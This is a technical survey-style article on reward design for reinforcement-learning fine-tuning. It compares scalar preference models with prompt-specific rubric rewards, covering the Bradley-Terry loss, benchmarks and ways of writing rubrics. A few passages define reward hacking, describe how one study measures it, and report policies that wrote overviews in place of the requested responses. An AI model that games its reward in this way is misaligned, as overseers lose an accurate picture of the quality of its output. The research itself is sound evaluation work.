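# Rubric Rewards and Scalar Reward Models in the Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Generative Models

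## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and its two kinds of reward

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model or an image generator. By then the model can already write fluent text or draw plausible pictures, because its developers have trained it to imitate a large collection of human work. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that it produces more of the outputs people want. Reinforcement learning needs only a number, called the reward, for each output the model produces, rather than an example to copy.

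Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect of the later training stages by comparing two models' responses to the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only imitation training, gives the right name but then continues with state governors, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of his terms in two sentences. Imitation training corrects the model one word at a time against a fixed text. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses and can push the model away from bad ones as well as towards good ones.

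For a maths problem, the reward can come from an answer key. Most requests have no answer key, so developers must build something that scores the outputs. One option is a scalar reward model, which is trained on human preferences and gives each output a single number. The other is a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. A second AI model checks the output against these criteria.

### The training loop

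In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model being trained is called the policy, and the request it responds to is the prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for a recall notice for a kettle in at most 100 words. The policy picks each word partly at random, so it can write several different notices for the same prompt. Each notice is a rollout. A scorer gives every rollout a reward, and an update then changes the policy's parameters to make the wording of high-reward notices more probable and the wording of low-reward notices less probable. Training repeats this cycle with other prompts, usually for hundreds of steps. The number of rollouts per prompt varies. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, while *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) used four.

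*RubricArmor* (2026) gives the goal of all this in one line:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a rollout, $\pi_{\theta}$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $s(x,y)$ is the reward. The goal is to find the parameters that maximize the average reward when the policy answers the prompts itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty for the policy drifting too far from the model they started with. How strongly the update reinforces a rollout depends on its advantage, which is how far it scored above a baseline. The common algorithms PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they get that baseline.

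The expression contains no term for quality, so the update raises whatever number $s$ returns. This is also why the loop works on pictures and video as well as text. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of visual generators, describes a video system called HuDA whose reward combines only two signals: the confidence of a program that detects human figures and a measure of how well the video matches the prompt over time. Human evaluators still preferred its output to the baseline's 73% of the time.

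### Why the reward is hard to define

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It doesn't suit the kettle notice, because thousands of notices would be good and matching against a stored answer would penalize most of them. A program could count the words and search for a phone number, but it could not reliably detect whether a sentence amounts to marketing.

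*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the general situation as one in which "there is no program that computes the system's objective". People can judge the outputs instead, but they do not always agree on what they are judging. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) discusses a request for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. It is easy to settle whether a text is a questionnaire, but harder to settle whether it is "helpful", because raters hold different ideas of what the word requires.

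The reward in such cases is a proxy, something measurable used in place of a quality that nobody can measure directly. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF a proxy at best, and therefore treats control of the optimisation as a central difficulty of the method. Training optimises the proxy for as long as it runs, even where increasing the reward no longer serves the real aim.

### Three ways to score an output

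To build a scalar reward model, developers show people two outputs for the same prompt, ask them to pick the better one, and train the model to give the preferred output a higher score. During reinforcement learning, the model reads a prompt and a rollout and returns a score, say 1.7 for one kettle notice and 0.9 for another. It conveniently needs no preparation for a new prompt, but its standard of quality is contained in parameters learned from those comparisons. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, point out that publishing them would not do much to reveal that standard, since no one can summarise the combined effect of so many.

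A holistic judge score requires no preference training. Developers show a general-purpose language model the prompt and the rollout and ask for one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on two versions of this score. In Direct-Likert, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. In Reference-Likert, the judge also saw a reference answer, from an expert or a stronger model, and rated the response against it. For the kettle notice, the judge might give 8 out of 10 in either version.

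For a rubric reward, somebody, or more often a language model, first writes down what a good answer to this prompt must do. The kettle rubric has five criteria, with weights for their importance:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells owners to stop using the kettle | 5 |
| Gives the phone number | 2 |
| Stays within 100 words | 1 |
| Contains no marketing language | 1 |
| Names the kettle's model | 1 |

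The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, normally 1 for met and 0 for unmet, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. The weights here add up to 10. A notice that meets every criterion except the phone number earns 8 of the 10, or 0.8. The holistic judge also gave 8 out of 10, but the five verdicts show that the lost 0.2 was for the phone number. A notice that doesn't tell owners to stop using the kettle earns at most 0.5.

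All three methods give the training algorithm a single number. For rubrics, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) defines a function that reduces the list of verdicts to one value. Some systems don't produce separate verdicts. In one variant that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge reads the full rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, and the rubric arm of *Rethinking Reward Supervision* works in much the same way. This whole-rubric scoring lies between a holistic judge score and a rubric reward with separate verdicts, because the criteria are explicit but the judge weighs them without showing how.

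Many papers that report an advantage for rubrics compare them with a holistic judge score and never train against a scalar reward model. This is easy to miss because papers describe both kinds of reward as "scalar". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, contrast rubrics with the opaque "scalar reward signals" of traditional RLHF, which come from preference-trained models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rubric as a replacement for "a single scalar judge score".

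*Rubrics as Rewards* has two rubric-free training baselines that supply a reward, Direct-Likert and Reference-Likert. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* likewise uses a general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, to compare each response with a reference answer and rate it from 1 to 10. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, replaces the rubric in one of its control experiments with a judge that scores every output on the same fixed dimensions. These are sensible controls, because when the same judge scores with and without a rubric, a difference in results is evidence about the rubric's effect. However, that difference is weak evidence of how a well-trained preference model would have performed in place of the judge.

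*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) is useful because it compares checklists, which are rubrics, with two existing reward models and with the checklist method's own judge working without a checklist. The reward models are Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. In the checklist method, the judge gives 25 scores between 0 and 100 for each checklist item, and the method averages them. In the control, the judge scores the response as a whole in the same way.

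### From fixed rules to per-prompt rubrics

Written criteria were first used in this kind of training as fixed rules that applied to every conversation. DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue system presented by Glaese and colleagues in 2022, had 23 such rules, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. Human raters received one rule at a time, tried to talk the system into breaking it, and recorded whether it did. The researchers used those records to train a model that estimates the probability of a violation for any given rule. The reward was the sum of the average rule score, a score from a model of human preferences, and smaller automatic terms for valid and concise output. Sparrow combined a scalar reward model with something close to a rubric three years before per-prompt rubrics became a common training reward.

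Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published a few months later, used about ten written principles. A language model compared pairs of responses to harmful requests and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these comparisons with human comparisons on helpfulness and trained a preference model on both. This scalar reward model supplied the reward during reinforcement learning, so the principles influenced the reward only through the training data. In 2024, according to Shan and Shao, a method named Rule Based Rewards put written rules into the reward directly, mainly for safety.

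Meanwhile, people who test models were moving towards criteria specific to each prompt. Qin and colleagues had experts break 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. Three specialists in language processing graded model answers twice, first with an overall mark from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. They agreed more often on the questions, especially for the harder instructions. *WildBench* (2024) gave each test query a checklist of five to ten questions, which went into the judge's instructions. The largest effort of this kind was HealthBench (2025). *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, produced by 262 physicians in 60 countries.

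In mid-2025, researchers began using rubrics to train models as well as grade them. The checklist study generated checklists for 130,000 instructions, used the scores to choose the better of two responses, and then trained on those pairs. Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy sampled responses, a judge scored them against 7 to 20 criteria, and GRPO updated the policy using the scores. They covered about 20,000 prompts in medicine and as many in science, with language models writing the rubrics from reference answers. They also observed that a verifiable reward is a special case of their method, a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer is correct.

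Shan and Shao fit the whole sequence into one scheme, in which a constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the prompt and a rubric adds what matters once the prompt is known. The kettle rubric, for example, includes a phone number, which no general principle about helpfulness would mention.

### Four properties and how to test them

Advocates of rubrics claim benefits beyond better results. Shan and Shao list interpretability and controllability among the reasons for using them, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, adds that explicit criteria make evaluation harder to game. These terms are loose enough to describe almost any reward, so each needs a test that a reward could fail.

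A reward is interpretable if a person can tell, from what the scorer returns, why one output received a higher reward than another. To test this, someone can read the verdicts on a kettle notice, predict that adding the phone number will raise the reward by 0.2, add it, and check the new reward. A readable list of criteria fails this test if the verdicts are unreliable. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, therefore recommend measuring agreement separately for each criterion with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. They also warn against relying on the judge's written explanations, which may be rationalisations after the fact.

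A reward is composable if people can add, remove or combine its parts and get the intended changes in behaviour without disrupting other behaviour. Glaese and colleagues ran an early test of this with Sparrow. When they trained it on the preference score alone, raters liked its answers better but it broke more rules. Adding the rule score reduced violations, and raters still preferred the system to the version before this training. The two scores could not be added directly, though, because they had different ranges, so the researchers first had to normalise each one.

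User control is the control held by the people who set the aims of training, such as a product team or a group of doctors. They have it to the extent that they can change what training rewards by editing something they understand, and the trained policy then changes as they intended. A fair test is to raise the weight on including a phone number, train again, and count how many recall notices now include one. The test should also record anything the change made worse. One stated motive for Constitutional AI was to change the objective without collecting new human labels. Editing a rubric affects only later training runs.

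Resistance to gaming is the degree to which intended quality keeps rising as the proxy reward rises. Reward hacking is the opposite, where the reward rises but quality stays the same or falls. Mahmoud and colleagues measure part of this with an exploitation rate. At regular points in training, they collect the criteria that the training judge has just begun to mark as met and have three stronger models from different families check the same responses. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models judge unmet.

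That number measures only the judge's mistakes. A kettle notice could give a false cause for the fault and still meet all five criteria, so every verdict would be correct. To catch such cases, Mahmoud and colleagues also have strong judges rate the responses overall, without the rubric. Such ratings can also be used for a policy trained on a scalar reward model, which has no per-criterion verdicts for a panel to check.

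## How a preference model turns comparisons into one score

A scalar reward model is trained on pairs of outputs, each labeled only with which one is better. Someone comparing two kettle notices might choose the first because the second lacks a phone number or has the wrong tone, but the dataset doesn't record the reason. From many thousands of these labels, the model has to learn to score a single notice without comparing it to another.

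### Collecting the comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, set a pattern that many later projects followed. Lambert describes how its labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt are so similar that the reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the rest of the data. InstructGPT's developers therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training batch and averaged their loss.

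*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists known correct answers and the judgements of language models as sources of labels besides people. Version 0.2 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used scalar model, was trained on about 80,000 pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Its developers had first removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with a benchmark's prompts.

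### The Bradley-Terry loss

The network is usually an existing language model with one small layer added. This layer takes the model's internal state at the end of the response and converts it into a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then converts two such numbers into the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

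$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the network gives one kettle notice a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to a labeller preferring the first notice. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37, if the labeller did prefer the first, and $-\log 0.31$, or about 1.17, if the labeller preferred the second. The update pushes the two scores apart in the first case and towards each other in the second. The push is more than twice as strong in the second case because its strength equals the probability the model gave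 to the wrong answer, which is 0.69 rather than 0.31.

The size of the gap reflects how often people choose one output over the other. If 100 people compare these two notices and 69 choose the first, the average loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(69/31)$, which is again 0.8. The gap doesn't directly measure how much better people think the chosen output is.

Some projects record how strongly labellers prefer one response to another, for example by having them mark each response from 1 to 5. Most then keep only which response was preferred. Llama 2's developers instead subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores when computing the loss. With marks of 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, which would raise the loss on the kettle pair from 0.37 to about 2.3. The loss would stay high until the network had moved the scores much further apart. Lambert notes that the developers of Llama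 3 dropped the margin because it brought diminishing improvements.

Developers usually train the model for only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting, although Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best models for two passes. After training, developers freeze the network and use its output as the reward.

### What the number holds and what it loses

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 0.5 to both kettle scores gives 1.7 and 0.9 but leaves the probability at 69% and the loss at 0.37. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the added constant can depend on the prompt. A reward model could add 10 to every response about kettles and subtract 10 from every response about poetry without changing its training loss. A higher score for a recall notice (1.2) than for a sonnet (0.9) is therefore not evidence that the notice is better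 of its kind.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports some scores that fit this description. The larger 27B Skywork model gave 25.5 to a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and 77.2 to an answer about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service. A judge with a checklist gave them 95.2 and 83.6, reversing their order. The constant cancels out when training compares rollouts for the same prompt, but it affects averages across prompts and any single pass mark used for all of them.

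The missing constant would matter little if the gaps between scores were right. When comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it recovers the true scores up to that constant, a result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) takes from a long line of statistical work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that preferences must be transitive, come from a single underlying quantity, and not depend on who is comparing, but that real preferences often violate these conditions. Labellers might prefer notice A to B for its tone, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it gives more detail. No three scores can reproduce that cycle, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

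Annotators often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on a well-known Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The paper also analyses HelpSteer2, in which several people rated the same response from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of examples, and 24% of examples received both low and high ratings. Disagreement was much rarer on some qualities. In a second dataset, MultiPref, annotators agreed completely about harmlessness on 87% of examples.

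A scalar model has to represent split opinions and mild uncertainty the same way. A 69% preference for one kettle notice could mean everybody found the two nearly equal, or that 69 people strongly wanted a blunt warning and 31 strongly wanted a gentle one. Both produce a score gap of 0.8. Wang and colleagues also cite Siththaranjan and others (2024), who showed that training this way on mixed preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. Under this rule, a slight preference held by 60 people outweighs a strong one held by 40.

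The score similarly mixes different aspects of quality. A notice that is accurate but stiff and one that is friendly but vague can both score 1.2, so the score doesn't show how they differ. The network also learns features that merely tend to accompany preferred responses, such as length.

### Preference models for images

The same method can be used for image generators, with a network that takes both the image and the prompt as input. ImageReward (2023) learned from about 137,000 comparisons. For each prompt, written by a real user, trained annotators rated several generated images and then ranked them from best to worst. As with InstructGPT, each ranking yields many pairs. The network is BLIP, an existing model of images and text, with an added layer that outputs the score.

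HPSv2 (2023) used a larger collection, about 798,000 choices over some 434,000 pairs of images. The images included real photographs and the output of nine generators, and the prompts came from photo captions and users of image generators. HPSv2 fine-tunes CLIP, which converts a text and an image into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. Before fine-tuning, a close match means roughly that the text describes the picture. Fine-tuning on the choices raises the match for images that people preferred, so the measure also comes to reflect visual appeal. If an image generated from the prompt "a red kettle" gets a low score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the kettle is the wrong colour or the picture is ugly.

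UnifiedReward (2025) starts from a larger vision-language model that can already answer questions about pictures. Its developers pooled existing image and video preference datasets that cover both generating pictures and describing them. The model writes its assessment as text, either scoring one output or choosing between two. This makes it a generative reward model, a type that developers also use to judge text.

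### Designs between one number and a list of criteria

ArmoRM, a text model from 2024, predicts 19 separate attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and instruction following, before it produces a reward. Its training data, as Wang and colleagues describe them, combine several public sources into 569,000 samples, each with ratings for only some of the attributes. A small gating network then reads the prompt and sets the weights for the final sum:

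$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

If there were only two attributes, helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and coherence with a weight of 0.3, a kettle notice that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for coherence would receive 0.78. This calculation is much like the weighted sum in a rubric reward, and a person can read the 19 attribute scores. However, the attributes are the same for every prompt, so none of them specifically covers the phone number. The attribute scores also come from a trained network, and there is no written test for them that a person could apply to the same notice.

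A prompted judge can use fixed attributes too. One baseline in the checklist study follows UltraFeedback, a method in which a language model rates each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The reward is the average of the four ratings.

Wang and colleagues used ArmoRM's training data to train a model that keeps a range of possible scores for each attribute. A small network turns random noise into a response's 19 attribute scores, and repeating this 32 times gives each attribute 32 scores, which can form separate clusters. The helpfulness scores formed separate clusters 63% of the time when human ratings included both low and high marks for helpfulness, and 38% of the time when people roughly agreed, so the clusters are only a loose sign of disagreement. They still have some practical value, since setting aside the 30% of decisions about which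 the model was least certain raised its accuracy at choosing the more helpful of two responses from 81% to 88%. For reinforcement learning, the researchers average the scores for all 19 attributes into one reward.

A generative reward model writes out its judgement. In the instructions Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, an early and influential chatbot test, the judge first explains how two answers compare and then gives a letter for the better one or for a tie. Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to do this or train one for the purpose. People can inspect the explanation, but the verdict is still a single letter or number.

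*OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, adds written criteria to a model trained on preferences. Its Rubric-RM consists of two fine-tuned language models. The first writes a rubric for the prompt, and the second uses the rubric to decide which of two responses is better. The training rubrics came from comparing preferred and rejected responses, and the researchers discarded any rubric that led a judge to contradict the recorded preference. With 8 billion parameters per model, Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 on a set of reward-model tests. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 57.7 when prompted to do the same two steps without fine-tuning.

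Rubric-RM uses criteria written for the prompt but returns a single verdict on the pair of responses, rather than one for each criterion. ArmoRM returns 19 separate scores but has no criteria written for the particular prompt. A reward can therefore have prompt-specific criteria or separate scores without having both.

### What a plain scalar model does well

A scalar model takes little compute to run because it reads each response once and outputs a score immediately. A generative judge has to run its network again for every word or part of a word it writes, and a rubric judge may repeat this process for every criterion. In the checklist study, grading the responses for 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight H100 processors, partly because the judge had 72 billion parameters and produced 25 scores for each checklist item. With three scores per item, the grading took 32 hours.

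A preference model's scores are also finely graded, so two rollouts seldom tie. When they do, training has no basis for favoring one over the other. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models and counted a pair as correct only if the right response scored strictly higher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to rate each response on its own, got 43.8% of pairs right, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties probably explain much of this, since a judge that gives whole-number scores will often give two responses the same score.

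Scalar models are attractive mainly because they can respond to qualities that nobody has managed to write down. In one example from the checklist study, the prompt was "make a sentence with 'dense'". One response described trees so close together that sunlight hardly reached the ground. The other described a forest floor "blanketed with a thick, lush layer of dense vegetation". Both met the checklist, and its judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0. The study treats this gap as a fault, on the grounds that reward models are too sensitive to wording. But many readers would call the first sentence better written, and a policy trained to write fiction would benefit from a reward that reflects the difference. One pair can't show whether Skywork was detecting quality or reacting to noise.

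### How accurate current reward models are

*RewardBench 2* tests this more systematically. It has 1,865 prompts, most written by real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, uses tasks such as naming a colour of the rainbow, which have several equally good answers. A model does well in Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct answers similar scores. The table shows results for two scalar models from the Skywork V2 series and two general-purpose models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges.

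| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | Scalar | 75.5 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 92.2 | 96.6 | 67.4 |

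A scalar model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average in the published ranking, although the judges in that ranking date from 2025 and newer ones would probably do better. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), Qwen3-4B averaged 55.8 on the five domains other than Ties when prompted as a judge without a rubric. The smaller Skywork model, which is built on Qwen3-4B, averages 77.1 on the same five. The two studies used slightly different test sets and methods, but a gap of 21 points suggests that preference training improves a small model a great deal.

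Higher accuracy doesn't reliably lead to a better policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to a question, and the quality of the choices had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models and had seen similar prompts. Even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they started from a different base model than the policy did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

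Some developers nevertheless use an accuracy threshold. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, gives about 90% as a common threshold for a training reward. The best judge it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. Judging completion is a yes-or-no decision, so the figure doesn't carry over to questions of taste.

Scalar models are weakest when the prompt sets an unusual standard. All four models in the table score lowest on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Zhou and Li ran a similar test of style. They generated four responses to each question in different styles, then wrote new prompts that each suited only one response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. The best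 reward model picked the right response out of four 49% of the time, as did Skywork's V2 model on Qwen3 8B, which averages 78.4 on *RewardBench 2*. Scalar models still led the comparison, so the prompted judges in the study had not overcome this weakness either.

Every kind of model has difficulty judging an individual's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the response that suits a particular person. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain.

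## How a rubric is written for each prompt

A preference model learns its standards from thousands of comparisons, but with a rubric, someone has to write the standards down for each prompt before the judge can score a response. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether one rubric could serve every prompt by training a policy with four fixed criteria, which required each response to be correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. It did worse than policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics, and the researchers attribute this to the requirements and common mistakes that generic criteria miss. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and found that rubrics written for the individual question were best at picking the better of two responses.

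Researchers largely agree that a good criterion should be atomic and self-contained. An atomic criterion checks only one thing. "Gives the phone number and the opening hours" checks two, so it has no right verdict for a notice that gives only the number. A self-contained criterion includes the information needed to check it. For example, a judge can't check "gives the correct phone number" unless the criterion states the number. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* adds that criteria should be objective, because rewarding a bad response often harms training more than failing to reward a good one. Together, the criteria should cover everything that matters, which is much harder to check.

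### From the instruction alone, or from flawed responses

The simplest method is to give a language model the instruction and ask for a checklist. For the kettle recall notice, this might produce "Is the text a recall notice?" and "Does it stay within 100 words?" Both items restate the request, and neither tests for information that recall notices often leave out.

The checklist study's alternative starts with responses to the instruction from four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the responses vary in quality. A 72-billion-parameter model reads them, lists the ways a response could fail as checklist items, and rates each item's importance from 0 to 100. If the smallest model's notice describes the fault but doesn't tell owners to stop using the kettle, the larger model can turn that omission into an item.

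The researchers compared these candidate-based checklists with direct ones, by hand on 50 of the easier InFoBench instructions and with GPT-4o on all 500.

| Quality | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, GPT-4o | Direct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows naturally from the instruction | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Objective | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Comprehensive | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
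| Atomic | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |

In both checks, the candidate-based checklists scored better on objectivity, atomicity and overall preference, and the direct ones scored better on naturalness. The results differ on comprehensiveness, where GPT-4o rated the direct checklists higher. They also differ on the size of the atomicity gap. The researchers found a 22-point advantage for the candidate-based checklists, while GPT-4o rated almost every item atomic under either method. The different sets of instructions may partly explain these differences.

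Training a policy with each kind of checklist is a more useful test. On InFoBench, the two policies scored about the same, 84.3 with direct checklists and 84.1 with candidate-based ones, up from 78.1 before training. On FollowBench, another test of instruction following, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with direct checklists and to 75.3% with candidate-based ones. On IFEval, which uses constraints that a program can verify, the share of prompts with every constraint met under strict scoring fell from 72.5% to 69.5% with direct checklists and was almost unchanged, at 72.6%, with candidate-based ones.

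Even the candidate-based checklists did not stop policies in early experiments from sometimes writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that requires the response to address the request directly and suit its context. This item contains two requirements, so it breaks the study's own rule that items be atomic.

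### From a reference answer

Flawed responses can remind a writer model of something it knows, but they won't supply a medical fact that it doesn't. In Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), Gunjal and colleagues gave the writer model the question together with a reference answer. Their instructions ask for 7 to 20 items, each with a short title, a one-sentence description, a weight and one of four labels:

| Label | What it covers | Weight |
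|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts or safety checks without which the response is invalid | 5 |
| Important | Reasoning, completeness or clarity | 3 to 4 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 |
| Pitfall | Mistakes or omissions common for this question | −1 or −2 |

The finished rubrics average 7.5 items, close to the minimum. In one medical example, the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies the patient's base deficit by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents, and then recommends about 150 as a safer start. The rubric makes both the formula and the figure of 150 essential, and a writer model without the reference might well have left out the 150.

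A reference answer doesn't guarantee a sound rubric, though. One science question asks about the solubility of boric acid and about the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers. The one-sentence reference answer says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The writer model produced seven rubric items, most of them from its own knowledge, and one of the important ones requires an explanation of immulcifiers. A policy trained on this rubric loses reward if it only points out that the word doesn't exist.

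The researchers measured the effect of the reference by training policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing them on 1,000 others. The table shows the rubric results alongside those of the two rubric-free judges.

| | Judge without a rubric | Judge with a model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The judge reads the reference answer in the left column, while only the rubric's writer reads it in the right column. A rubric written without a reference adds about eight points, as does showing the judge a reference without a rubric. The two together add 12.

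Changing the model that wrote the rubrics mattered somewhat less. When six different models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the resulting scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics did best, and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did nearly as well as those from a 72-billion-parameter one (31.9% and 32.7%).

### Rubrics written by experts

In the same experiment, training with the physicians' own HealthBench rubrics gave 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics with references. The difference is too small to rank the two sources, though the physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage because the test is also graded with physicians' rubrics. Another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, also on HealthBench with reference-based rubrics from o3-mini, gave 37.2%, so results for similar rubrics can differ by more than a point.

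*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* found that human-written rubrics generally trained better policies than rubrics o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. Annotators wrote rubrics for 1,500 general training prompts, with about 10 criteria each, and experts wrote rubrics for 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 each. Policies trained with the human rubrics scored higher on seven of nine measures. On held-out general prompts, for example, they won 62.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with o3-mini's rubrics. The exceptions were a difficult science test and a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length, and both gaps were under half a point.

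The two studies may not conflict. In the second one, o3-mini apparently worked without reference answers, and in RaR, physicians' rubrics also beat model-written ones that lacked references, by 34.8% to 32.0%. Expert knowledge seems to matter more than whether an expert writes the criteria. That knowledge also makes rubrics expensive. ResearchRubrics, another expert-written collection, covers only 101 questions. *RubricRAG* tries to reuse such work by searching existing questions and their expert rubrics for material for a new question's rubric.

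### Writing rubrics at scale

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated rubrics in three stages for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat.

1. A model writes a candidate rubric from the prompt, a sample response and a set of principles about good rubrics. The response keeps the criteria from becoming vague or irrelevant.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do this in parallel. A model then merges their candidates, removing duplicates and settling conflicts.
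3. A model examines two of the highest-scoring responses for the prompt and adds criteria for whatever makes a response exceptional. For a programming task, "Is the code correct?" might become a demand that the code handle unusual inputs within a given running time.

The last stage is meant to prevent ties between rollouts, which become common once a good policy meets every criterion. With the harder criteria, even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scores only about 0.6 on average. The rubrics also become long, averaging more than 30 criteria in medicine and writing, although the project's principles set a maximum of 25.

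The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with the rubrics from each step. With rubrics written by prompting GPT-5.1 directly, the policy scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the sample response and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. As in RaR, the largest gain came from giving the rubric writer something concrete to work from.

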